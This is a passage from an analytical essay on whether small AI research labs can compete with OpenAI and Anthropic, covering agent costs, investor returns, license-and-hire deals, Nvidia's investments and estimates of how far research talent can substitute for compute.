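hours = 0.5 + (1 − success rate) × 3

| Kind of work | Success rate | Hours with an agent | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
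| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.1 | 62% |
| All two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% | 2.1 | 29% |
| Code that serves models | 25% | 2.75 | 8% |

The checking time is a guess, and a failed attempt often produces something useful, so the real savings may be larger. The order of the rows matters more than the numbers. Agents help least with code that serves models, which companies with products learn to write well and small labs tend to lack the skill to write. A lab without customers still needs some of this code, since reinforcement learning requires a model to write huge numbers of answers during training. But the rate for all tasks doubled in seven months, and if the weak spots improve at a similar speed, small teams won't lack this skill for long.

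The agents are not cheap. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. For a team of 50 working 250 days a year:

50 × $2,400 × 250 = $30 million

If the agents worked every day of the year, the bill would be about $44 million. It could be higher, because $2,400 is a median and a few very heavy users could raise the average well above it.

A well-funded neolab can easily pay this. It is less than half a percent of what Safe Superintelligence has raised, and salaries of $1 million each for the same 50 people would total $50 million. It would be a heavier expense for PSI. Twenty people using AI at OpenAI's rate would cost $12 million a year, a fifth of all the money PSI announced in September.

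OpenAI also pays less for the same AI, because it pays what the model costs to run instead of the list price. At a gross margin of 40%, the figure reported for Anthropic in 2025, AI that sells for $2,400 costs the seller $1,440. That would cut the annual bill for 50 researchers by $12 million, to $18 million, but a difference of that size is not what keeps a small lab from catching OpenAI.

### Why the leaders may gain more

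Agents help a lab produce ideas and code with less work, but it still needs chips to test them. If a team's agents prepare ten experiments a day and it has chips to run only two, it gains little from the other eight. OpenAI and Anthropic have many more chips for research than any neolab, so they can use more of what their agents produce. Agents also run on chips, and when chips are scarce, a company that owns both the model and the computers can serve its own researchers first.

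The leaders also use their best models before anyone else. PSI's case is unusual because Anthropic let an outsider use a model that the public couldn't buy. Most small teams have to wait for a release, and the wait may be getting longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

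In the same announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work on making AI more powerful. This slows Anthropic slightly but doesn't directly help small teams, since they can't use the model during those two weeks either.

A simple model shows how much a delay might cost. Suppose a lab's pace of research depends only on how good its AI is, and that the pace doubles at regular intervals as the AI improves. A lab that has to use older models then works at this fraction of the leader's pace:

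relative pace = 2^(−delay ÷ doubling time)

| Research pace doubles every | With a 14-day delay | With an eight-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 97% | 63% |
| Three months | 90% | 16% |

The best open models are usually estimated to trail the frontier by eight months. If AI speeds up research slowly, a small team that is eight months behind works at a bit under two-thirds of the leader's pace. Good ideas might make up for that. If the pace of research doubles every three months, the team has almost no chance of catching up, even with as many chips as the leader. Research also depends on chips and people, so these two scenarios exaggerate the effect of the weaker model.

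### Is funding a neolab a bet against self-improving AI?

The table's second row is close to what FutureSearch expects. FutureSearch argues that people who fund neolabs must not believe in recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, because otherwise they would expect the labs with the best models and the most chips to pull away. It forecasts that neolabs will build their first frontier models in the 2030s, and it expects OpenAI or Anthropic to have built superintelligence by then. On this view, a neolab's investors are betting that language models will plateau, and FutureSearch notes that every such prediction so far has failed.

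FutureSearch concedes that the bet is "not illogical." The bet would succeed if AI becomes hugely disruptive but takes ten years or more to do so, perhaps by a different method. FutureSearch thinks this is a narrow range of futures. It helped produce the timelines behind *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI self-improvement, so it came to the question with a strong view.

The argument infers too much about what investors believe. A venture investor can think a plateau is unlikely and still find the shares worth their price. Somebody who bought shares in Safe Superintelligence at a valuation of $32 billion would break even on average, ignoring later share sales and the time value of money, if the company had a 3.2% chance of being worth $1 trillion. If the investor also thinks there is a 50% chance that the leaders' AI starts improving itself and makes the shares worthless, the company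 needs a 6.4% chance of reaching $1 trillion in the cases where that doesn't happen. If the investor puts the chance of self-improvement at 80%, the company needs a 16% chance, which is a lot to expect of 50 people. But the investor could also be paid much sooner if a larger company bought the lab, as DeepMind's first backers were.

Alphabet is the clearest example of an investor that gains whether the leaders pull away or a newcomer has the better idea. It owns Google DeepMind and holds shares in Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop, so its investment in Discovery Loop doesn't show that it expects AI progress to stall.

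Discovery Loop fits the argument badly, as FutureSearch partly admits. Its founders are betting that AI will soon do research well, which is the first half of recursive self-improvement. They reject only the second half, that the gains will all go to whoever owns the best model. For them to be right, the owners have to keep selling their best models at a reasonable price and without much delay. PSI shows that an owner will sometimes share even an unreleased model with a team of about 20. Anthropic's pause on general releases shows how quickly this access could change, for reasons unrelated to competition.

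This reply is a much better defense of the investors than of the labs, because a fund can sensibly buy shares in ten neolabs and expect nine to fail, while a researcher joins only one. OpenAI, which said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it already had an automated research intern, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At its current rate of spending, Reflection would run out of money at about the same time.

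## How long investors will pay for research without revenue

Reflection's investors will probably have to decide by 2028 whether to keep paying for its chips. Three earlier AI startups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, had each raised large sums to train their own models, but their founders gave up before their investors did. In 2024 the leaders of each moved to a much bigger company.

They left through license-and-hire deals, in which a large company hires a startup's leading staff and pays to license its technology without buying the startup.

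### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. The company raised about $1.5 billion, according to GeekWire. In May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a sympathetic companion. Ten months later Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 staff. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* divides the reported $650 million payment into $620 million for a license and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring.

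Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) records that the departing team could keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's funding. Microsoft told the regulator that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's models because its chatbot, Pi, had too few users. Microsoft wanted approval, so it had a reason to describe Inflection as weak, but the CMA's own figures support that description. Pi ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, with at most 5% of the total, and it barely grew while many rivals did. The CMA ruled that hiring a team with the right know-how can count as a merger, but it cleared this one because Inflection was too small for the deal to matter to competition.

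Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* that Inflection would use the fee to help repay its investors with a modest return. But $650 million is less than half of what Inflection had raised, so the fee alone can't have repaid everyone. Microsoft was one of the investors, which may explain part of the difference.

Adept built software agents that operated programs on a user's computer, for example to find job candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a company's database. *Amazon Onboards Adept* notes that the startup had planned to release a full version in 2024 and had talked to several companies, including Meta, about a sale. That June, Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and most of the staff. Adept said that raising money for its own models would have taken too much of its attention (GeekWire).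 *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that investors roughly recovered the $414 million they had put in, and that Adept kept about $25 million to continue operating.

Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, and Daniel De Freitas left Google to start Character.AI in 2021. Its service let people chat with invented characters, and the company used those conversations to help train its own model, which is the advantage that products are supposed to give a lab. About 20 million people used the service each month, according to Capital Brief. But when Google hired the founders in August 2024, Character.AI largely stopped building large models and switched to open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama. Its interim chief executive said it couldn't keep up with better-funded rivals.

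Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024) argues that Character.AI's founders didn't want to spend their time raising billions of dollars, even though investors were willing. The company's backers received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round (*Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*).

| Lab | Raised | Product | Hired by | What investors got |
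|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | Free chatbot with few users | Microsoft | A modest return, by press reports |
| Adept | $414 million | Full version not released | Amazon | Roughly their money back |
| Character.AI | $193 million | Chatbots with 20 million monthly users | Google | About 2.5 times the last share price |

Two of these labs had products that people used but lacked revenue on the scale of their training costs, so the products did not protect them. Character.AI's users were still worth something after the researchers left. EM360Tech puts Google's payment at $2.7 billion, which Character.AI used to buy out its investors and give ownership to its employees. *Character.AI in Talks to Sell or Raise Money* (Mascarenhas, Huang and Pau) reported that a year later the company was discussing a sale, or a new funding round at a valuation above $1 billion.

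The founders decided how much investors got back, which is worrying for investors. Venture investors usually hold shares that entitle them to be paid first when a company is sold, but a license-and-hire deal doesn't sell the company, so it need not trigger that right. Albergotti reports that Adept's founders arranged for Amazon's money to repay their backers, and suggests that people who may want to start another company don't like to leave investors with nothing. Radical Ventures, which invests in neolabs, warns that such deals can limit or exclude payments to investors. It still ranks being absorbed by a bigger company above running out of money, though below joining the frontier.

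### Twelve labs and a $1.3 trillion winner

Investors kept funding neolabs after the events of 2024. Radical counts more than 40 neolabs that have raised a combined $40 billion. By its figures, they raised roughly $37 billion of that in the latest year, including about $25 billion in the last six months. The total is less than the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026.

In GeekWire in May 2026, Oren Etzioni, the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, listed twelve labs that were worth billions and sold almost nothing.

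| Lab | Best-known founder | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Prometheus | Jeff Bezos | $16.2 billion | $38 billion |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | $3 billion | $32 billion |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin | $2.1 billion | $8 billion |
| Physical Intelligence | Sergey Levine | over $1 billion | $5.6 billion |
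| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | $1.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Recursive Superintelligence | Richard Socher | $650 million | $4.65 billion |
| Unconventional AI | Naveen Rao | $475 million | $4.5 billion |
| Humans& | Eric Zelikman | $480 million | $4.48 billion |
| Ricursive Intelligence | Anna Goldie | $335 million | $4 billion |
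| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Total | | about $29.6 billion | about $126.8 billion |

Bezos's lab accounts for more than half of the money, and the median lab has raised about $1.1 billion. The list also understates two of the labs as they stand now, because it leaves out the later rounds at Reflection and Safe Superintelligence. (Tinker, which Etzioni counted as a limited research release, has since become a real business for Thinking Machines.)

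Etzioni reasons that early-stage investors want ten times their money and most of these labs will return nothing, so one winner must earn the return for all twelve. Ten times $127 billion is about $1.3 trillion.

This looks too high at first, since investors paid in only $29.6 billion and ten times that is $296 billion. But they own only part of each lab. At the listed valuations, their money would buy about 23% of the twelve. If they also hold 23% of the winner, its total value must be:

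$296 billion ÷ 0.23 ≈ $1.3 trillion

So the sum is right for someone who owns the same percentage of every lab. For a fund that put equal amounts of money into each, the answer depends on which lab wins, because the winner's value has to grow 120-fold. That would make AMI Labs worth $420 billion or Safe Superintelligence worth $3.8 trillion.

Tenfold is a harsh target for the group as a whole, though. Investors hope for that return on a single deal because they expect others to fail, and a fund that triples its money overall has done very well. A winner worth $380 billion would triple the total investment. But the winner will have to sell more shares to pay for chips, and if that halves the early investors' stake, the company must be worth twice as much to give them the same return.

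The sum also leaves out time. Suppose investors want 25% a year on the whole group, which is a reasonable aim for something this risky. Ignoring new shares, the winner then has to be worth:

| Years until investors can sell | Growth needed | Value of the one winner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 times | $390 billion |
| 10 | 9.3 times | $1.2 trillion |
| 20 | 87 times | $11 trillion |

Etzioni's tenfold return is therefore about what investors would want after a ten-year wait. OpenAI has taken almost 11 years to reach the $1.25 trillion valuation at which it is now raising money. Sutskever told Patel that the AI he wants to build is 5 to 20 years away. Investors can wait 5 years, but no plausible success would earn them enough to justify waiting 20.

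### Why drug companies get their money in stages

Etzioni compares these labs most closely to biotech companies. About 80% of the biotech companies that went public in 2021 had no revenue. A drug takes about a decade and $1 billion to develop, and one that hasn't yet entered human trials has less than a 10% chance of reaching the market. Even so, a Bentley University study he cites found that 319 biotech companies that went public from 1997 to 2016 together created more than $100 billion for shareholders, although over half of them failed.

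But biotech investors pay in installments as results arrive, while neolab investors pay one large sum based on the founders' records. Etzioni expects this difference to cause the disappointment.

Paying in installments can save investors money. If ten labs each need $1 billion and one will succeed, paying everything at the start costs $10 billion. If investors instead pay each lab $200 million, find that five have clearly failed, and pay only the other five their remaining $800 million each, they spend $6 billion and still fund the winner.

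The saving depends on investors recognizing failure early. AI research has no equivalent of drug trials, which have fixed phases and results that outsiders can check. Nvidia's private look at Safe Superintelligence's research is probably the closest a neolab has come to one, and only Nvidia knows the result.

Being paid in installments would also hurt an AI lab more than a drug company. A drug company has a patent that keeps competitors away for years, so it can wait for the next installment. A new AI method may spread within months, and a lab that pauses to satisfy its investors could lose its lead.

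Neolabs get some of their money in stages, since each funding round lets investors reconsider, but investors and labs don't agree in advance on what a lab must show before the next round.

### What the money buys

Investors are mostly paying for the team. Etzioni points out that the founders of nearly every lab on his list came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. Backers hope the lab will become another OpenAI or, if it doesn't, that a bigger company will want the staff.

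If a larger company hired the team, investors would recover less than they might hope. Google hired about 30 people from Character.AI in a $2.7 billion deal, or about $90 million each. At that price, Safe Superintelligence's roughly 50 employees would bring $4.5 billion, which is a little over half of what the lab has raised and about 14% of its $32 billion valuation. Prices for the best researchers have risen since 2024. *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Kate Clark of offers above $300 million, but few of the 50 would get one.

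Researchers can also leave without anyone buying the company, as two of Thinking Machines' co-founders did when they returned to OpenAI. Clark reports that such departures rattled investors, who started asking founders more about their motives. Dave Munichiello, a managing partner at the venture firm GV, wants to know whether founders are in it for ten years or have "four houses that they need to pay" for.

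GV is an investor in Flapping Airplanes, which tries to avoid the problem by hiring people who aren't famous yet. The company wants to train models on less data. When it raised $180 million in January at a $1.5 billion valuation, it had 11 employees, including an 18-year-old high school student. Ashu Garg of Foundation Capital doubts that most such labs will succeed, because a model that is only slightly better than the alternatives doesn't matter.

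Some venture firms would rather avoid general-purpose labs. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) at the venture firm NEA calculate that companies building general models hold 93.6% of the $1.68 trillion valuation of private AI labs, nearly all of it in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. The remaining labs are worth about $108 billion combined. They recommend investing in specialist labs, which have data and ways of checking answers that general labs lack. NEA owns shares in several specialist labs, so it stands to gain if others follow the advice. Their best evidence is SAP's purchase in May 2026 of Prior Labs, a specialist in AI for tables of data, to which SAP committed more than €1 billion.

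They also write that investors in a neolab must be comfortable holding their shares for five to seven years before any commercial signal. The median lab on Etzioni's list could last that long only by staying small. Its $1.1 billion, spread over that period, is about $160 million to $220 million a year. If it spent 60% of that on compute, it could rent about 5,000 to 6,500 H100s. That is more than DeepSeek used to train V3, but under 1% of what OpenAI probably had for research at the end of 2025.

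### Two bets on a new method

Such a small budget makes sense if a new method can beat the leaders with fewer chips. Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs are both betting that one can.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable in London in 2025 to build superintelligence with the methods DeepMind used for its game-playing programs. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer of reinforcement learning "superlearners" (an LLM is a large language model). The argument for this kind of lab, as Radical summarizes it, is that language models compress and recombine what people already know, while a program that acts, sees the result and adjusts can discover things nobody has written down.

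Silver has good evidence that this works in games. In 2017 his team at DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It needed 4 of Google's AI chips to play, while the older version needed 48.

A lab that trains by self-play doesn't need a huge collection of text or millions of users, because the program makes its own data. Whether it needs less compute is unclear. Outside estimates put AlphaGo Zero's training at between 10^23 and 4 × 10^23 calculations, roughly as much as GPT-3's, to learn one board game. Self-play needs less outside data but more compute. It also needs a simulator that always gives the right result. The rules of Go provide one, but nobody has one for running a business or treating a patient.

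Ineffable has shown no results yet. It has announced a cloud deal. In September it gave six senior hires the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

AMI Labs is taking a different approach. Its founder, Yann LeCun, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was previously Meta's chief AI scientist. He has argued for years that predicting the next word will never produce human-level intelligence. He would rather train a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an environment, often from video.

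Predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details that no one could foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's preferred method turns each scene into an internal summary and predicts only that:

error = distance between the predicted summary and the actual summary

Training reduces this error, but the model could eliminate it without learning anything useful by giving every scene the same summary, so researchers have to design the training to prevent that. Researchers hope that a model that ignores unpredictable detail can be smaller and learn a new task from fewer examples.

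LeCun's former colleagues at Meta have produced some support for this. Their V-JEPA 2 model, released in June 2025, has 1.2 billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. After training on only 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could direct a robot arm to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them down in new places, succeeding 65% to 80% of the time. This reduces the robot data needed, but the model is a long way from writing software or proving theorems. AMI had no product on Etzioni's list, and the best evidence for its approach comes from Meta, which can continue the same research.

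A new method would erase the leaders' advantage only if they were slow to adopt it. Joshi and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models have copied every architectural advance of the past three years. Google may also learn early of a breakthrough at Ineffable, because it is an investor.

### Why Nvidia funds its own customers

Nvidia has invested in nine of the twelve labs on Etzioni's list. Radical finds that it is the most active strategic investor in AI model companies, ahead of every venture capital firm. Some of the money a lab raises can return to its investors as revenue. For example, Nvidia and Google both own part of Ineffable, which rents Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips from Google Cloud (Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). Nvidia has already sold those chips to Google.

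Radical puts compute at well over half of a neolab's spending. To see what this means for Nvidia, suppose the share is 60%, half of the money spent on compute ends up paying for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia keeps 70% of that as gross profit. For every $100 a lab spends, Nvidia then earns:

$100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = $21

If Nvidia supplied $10 of the $100, it would earn back twice its stake and still own the shares, but if it supplied the whole $100, it would recover only about a fifth. So a small stake in a large round costs Nvidia almost nothing, while its reported $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, most of what that lab has raised, is a real risk.

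Critics call this circular because Nvidia's investment comes back as revenue and makes demand for its chips look stronger than it is. The objection is weaker when chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, since Nvidia could have sold the same chips to someone else. In that case, Nvidia's gain from investing in Safe Superintelligence is an early view of its research and a lab less tied to Google's chips.

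Nvidia can therefore wait longer than a venture fund. But its willingness to keep investing depends partly on its own chip sales, so if AI spending falls, the neolabs could lose their most active backer just as other investors pull out.

### Money and strain in late 2026

Investors were still funding new labs at the end of 2026. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a lab with no product that raised $1 billion in nine months at a $6 billion valuation. In November Nvidia and Menlo Ventures backed Noeri, a lab for self-improving AI led by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, in a $110 million round (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). In December Discovery Loop announced its $1.2 billion seed round, which it described as oversubscribed, and reported that it had run more than 5,000 automated improvement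 loops since August (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round*).

These were all young companies, and labs that had already raised a first large sum were having a harder time. Thinking Machines' round was still open in November, at a lower asking price than a year before, and Reflection had reportedly been in talks with Nvidia that could end its independence. Safe Superintelligence did raise money, but from a chip supplier.

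Labs seldom announce failed funding rounds, so the public record makes investors look more willing to fund labs than they are. In Holmes' *Google, xAI and OpenAI Will Be Hard for Startups to Beat*, representatives of Fidelity and Atreides Management warned that new labs might be too late because the leaders already had models, users who supply data, and supercomputers. Atreides is itself an investor in a new lab, Safe Superintelligence.

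## How far skill can replace computing power, user data and engineers

A lab of fifty people that lacks the leaders' chips, user data and engineers has to make up for them with skill, pay for substitutes or do without. Researchers have studied the tradeoff between talent and compute in some detail but disagree about the result. The evidence on user data and engineers is thinner, and much of it comes from companies describing their own work.

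### What a new idea costs to find

Many of the methods behind today's language models took very little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) identifies 36 methods that developers used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three earlier models in the same two families. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 are open-weight models whose developers had described their training in detail.

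For each method, Barnett added up the calculations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the transformer paper, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 calculations on one machine with eight GPUs. Repeating them would now cost about $100, at the same rental price and chip speed that put a run of 10^26 calculations at $250 million.

He then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the methods with only eight H100s. Eight H100s rent for about $160,000 a year, so on this evidence even a very poor lab could have made those discoveries.

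That probably overstates what small labs can do, because Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, later tests of whether an idea still worked in a much larger model, and everything that closed labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. He also left out reinforcement learning. But researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, so the true share might also be higher.

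Discovery is also getting more expensive. Among methods that needed real training runs, the compute used grew about 2.5 times a year, while computing power per dollar grew only 1.3 times. If this continues, the median method in 2028 will take about 10^24 calculations, which would cost $2.5 million at the same prices. A lab testing 50 ideas of that size would spend $125 million, which a well-funded neolab can afford.

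A lab also has to benefit from the methods it finds, and better methods seem to help less at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed for pretraining 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, the gain over three years is about 16-fold for a lab that trains huge models and about threefold for one that trains small ones.

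A small lab also can't keep a discovery to itself for long. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. This helps followers, but leaders can copy small labs just as easily, especially those that publish. According to the same essay, OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute, developed many of the most notable ideas, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

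### Two opposite estimates from the same data

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In AI research, it is the percentage by which a lab raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress.

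Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year between 2014 and 2024, with headcounts from PitchBook, pay from accounts and job postings, and the rental price of chips. Their basic equation is:

ln(compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

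Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought far more of it per employee. The equation gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another version. They reasoned that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so they counted how many of these a lab can run. Each one gets more expensive as models grow, even though each calculation gets cheaper. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the labs spent a shrinking share of their money on wages. In this version σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

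The weakest part of the data is research compute, which the labs don't publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one-third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, by contrast, estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year. Using the wrong fraction would matter little if the true one were constant, because the equation depends on changes. But if it has changed a lot, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. They concede that their frontier-experiment result could be "badly wrong," because a fixed fraction implies that the number of such experiments never changed.

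By late 2026, nobody had settled how far skill can replace computing power. Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues call the estimates inconclusive. They suggest that a lab could give its teams random amounts of staff and compute and see which teams do best. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The newer model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves bottlenecks in experiment compute to future research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly established how much compute limits frontier research.

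In the meantime, there are the opinions of people who do the work:

- Five researchers at leading AI companies considered a future in which AI multiplied their labs' research labor 900-fold. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that they still expected compute for experiments to be a bottleneck.
- A researcher on Google's Gemini team, quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, guessed that ten times the compute would make the program about five times faster.
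- Eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a lab would go if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, according to Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

These opinions don't contradict one another, because compute and very good people could both be worth a great deal.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. He puts it above a well-known estimate of 0.7 for labor and machinery in American manufacturing because AI researchers can do things a factory can't, such as run smaller experiments and stop failing ones early. He also has a good objection to the frontier-experiment version. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, but progress in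 methods did not slow.

### What the elasticity means for a small lab

A standard formula shows how much depends on this number:

Y = (0.5·K^r + 0.5·L^r)^(1/r), where elasticity = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Y is the pace of research, K is compute and L is research talent, which covers both how many researchers a lab has and how good they are. The leader has K = 1 and L = 1, which gives Y = 1. The small lab has K = 0.05, a twentieth of the leader's compute. If the leader is OpenAI and it spends about $25 billion on research compute in 2026, the small lab spends about $1.25 billion.

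If the elasticity is 2, then r = 0.5 and the formula uses square roots. The small lab matches the leader when 0.5 × √0.05 + 0.5 × √L = 1, so √L is 1.78 and L is about 3.2. If the elasticity is 0.5, then r = −1 and the formula becomes:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ K + 0.5 ÷ L)

The compute term alone is 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10, so Y stays below a tenth however large L gets.

| Elasticity | Pace with the leader's talent | Pace with 3.2 times the talent | Talent needed to match the leader |
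|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 100% | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 22% | 40% | 20 times |
| 0.83 | 18% | 26% | about 5,400 times |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 9.8% | no amount is enough |

Under Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of the elasticity, the small lab could catch up if it had 2.7 times the leader's talent. If the elasticity is zero, as their other estimate suggests, the lab would stay at 5% forever. Across Davidson's range, catching up would be anywhere from difficult to hopeless.

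Giving talent and compute equal weight probably favors the small lab. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. In economic theory, a company that minimizes costs spends on each input in proportion to how much it matters, so talent should perhaps get a weight of one-third. With an elasticity of 1, the small lab would then need 400 times the leader's talent instead of 20 times. The Gemini researcher's guess implies a weight of about 0.7 for compute, which raises the requirement to roughly 1,000 times.

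All these figures refer to a lab's total talent. If the leader has 1,000 researchers and the small lab has 50, each of the 50 would have to be worth 63 of the leader's for the small lab to have 3.2 times the leader's talent. If each were worth ten, which would already be extraordinary, the small lab would have half the leader's talent. It would then work at 22% of the leader's pace with an elasticity of 2, or 9% with an elasticity of 0.5.

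The small lab looks much better if it has only one goal. Suppose the leader splits its people and chips equally among ten programs, in line with Sutskever's point about fragmented compute. Each program then has 100 researchers and twice the small lab's compute. If the small lab has 50 researchers, each worth ten of the leader's, it would move at about twice the pace of one program with an elasticity of 2, and at 91% of that program's pace with an elasticity of 0.5. On these invented but not absurd numbers, concentrating on one thing matters more than the elasticity does. The leader can still move its chips to the small lab's idea once that idea looks good.

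The formula is crude for gaps this large. Economists usually estimate elasticities where the ratio of inputs varies about twofold, and here it varies 20-fold or more. A reader of Davidson's post also pointed out that the formula's ceiling on the speedup depends on the starting point. If only one person worked on AI, with today's chips, the formula would absurdly imply that adding billions of brilliant colleagues could make progress only a few times faster.

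### Meta's expensive researchers

Meta's hiring in 2025 tested what talent could do, though at a company with plenty of chips. After its Llama 4 models disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from rivals at very high pay. He spent $14.3 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, to run it, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Meta Ships Muse Spark, the First Model From Alexandr Wang's Superintelligence Lab* (2026). Meta's announced infrastructure plans came to $65 billion, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

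The unit's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 points and fourth place, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On a revised scale in August, that first version scored 43 and a new version, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 54, seven points behind the leader (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026)). In September a variant of Muse Spark 1.3 that only Meta's partners could use came third overall with 62 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026)). Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley's *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)).

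By late October, when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index, no Meta model was in the top six. Meta's newer and larger Muse Wonder scores 44 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 21 below Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Meta is more competitive on price. Its small Muse Ember model matches Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36 points, for about a third of the cost per task.

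In about a year, new staff brought Meta, which already had chips and users but weak models, close to the top of the field. Part of the gain came from efficiency. VibeCodeHQ reports that Muse Spark's pretraining needs about a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick's did. Pretraining methods usually improve about threefold a year, according to work cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so Meta improved faster than the field. Some of that was probably catching up, using what its new staff already knew from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere.

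Meta's rise fits either view of the elasticity. In the formula, a lab with the leader's compute and a fifth of its talent works at 52% of the leader's pace if the elasticity is 2 and at 33% if it is 0.5. Hiring the missing talent closes the gap in either case, and it helps most when talent and chips are poor substitutes. Meta also changed its management, strategy and spending in the same period, so nobody can say how much the hires alone contributed. A neolab starts with the talent but lacks the chips, so Meta's success is weak evidence about its chances.

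### What users teach a model

Meta has billions of users, but its models improved only after it changed its researchers. Companies seldom publish how much they gain from user data. One exception is Cursor, which makes a program for writing software with AI help and trains some of its own models on what developers do in it.

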